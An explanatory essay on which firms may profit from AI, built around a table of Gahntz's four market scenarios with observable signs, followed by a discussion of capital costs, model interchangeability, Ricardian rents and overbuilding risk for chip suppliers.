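Gahntz's report *Who Wins AI?* describes four scenarios, which depend on how interchangeable models become and how much money it takes to build a competitive one. The scenarios and winners in the table are Gahntz's. The signs are based on measures that researchers already publish or could collect.

| Scenario | Models interchangeable? | Capital needed | Who gains most | Signs |
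|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Applications and companies with access to users | Newcomers with modest funding match the leaders within months, and open-weight models take a large share of spending as well as of tokens |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | Owners of infrastructure | Customers move quickly to the cheapest model, token prices follow the cost of computing, and few companies train new models |
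| Specialized Frontiers | Only for general work | Low | Developers with private data in one field | Different companies lead in law, medicine and engineering, and stay ahead when new general models appear |
| Big AI | No | High | The leading developers | Followers fall more than a year behind, and leaders can raise prices or train less without losing customers |

Gahntz compares Generic AI to medicines whose patents have expired, and Brent Crude AI to an oil market that only companies the size of Exxon can enter. Big AI is the only scenario that would justify the leading developers' current valuations. Europe has few leading developers, so it would do best under Specialized Frontiers, where its industrial companies' data and expertise would be useful.

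Token prices could fall in all four scenarios, so they are not on the list of signs. The gap between a developer's price and its inference cost is more informative, as is what happens when a rival releases a cheaper model of similar quality.

By late 2026, the capital required to lead was clearly high. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence* cites a projection that American cloud providers would spend $600 billion on AI infrastructure that year, twice as much as in 2024. The evidence on whether models are interchangeable is mixed. Followers catch up within months and developers are cutting prices, but many customers stayed with Claude when Google offered a cheaper model with a higher test score. The market for the most capable models therefore lies somewhere between Brent Crude AI and Big AI. The market for simpler work, where dozens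 of open-weight models compete, already resembles Generic AI.

Some developers could profit even if AI models were interchangeable. Oil is a standard product, but a producer with cheap wells can earn a great deal when expensive wells set the price. Ricardo described the same advantage for landlords with fertile land. If Google could produce a million tokens for 60 cents on its own chips, and the price had to be $1 to keep a less efficient rival in business, Google would keep 40 cents. Oil exporters have also raised prices by agreeing to pump less, but competing AI companies could not lawfully agree to limit their output.

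Suppliers of chips and computing power win while computing power is scarce, but the older industries give reasons to doubt Gahntz's conclusion that they win in every scenario. Every web business needed the fibre laid in the late 1990s, yet many of the companies that laid it went bankrupt because they had built too much. SK hynix made its heavy loss less than three years before its record profits. Chip rental prices would probably show a similar reversal first. If they fell steeply while customers were using more tokens than ever, supply would have overtaken demand.
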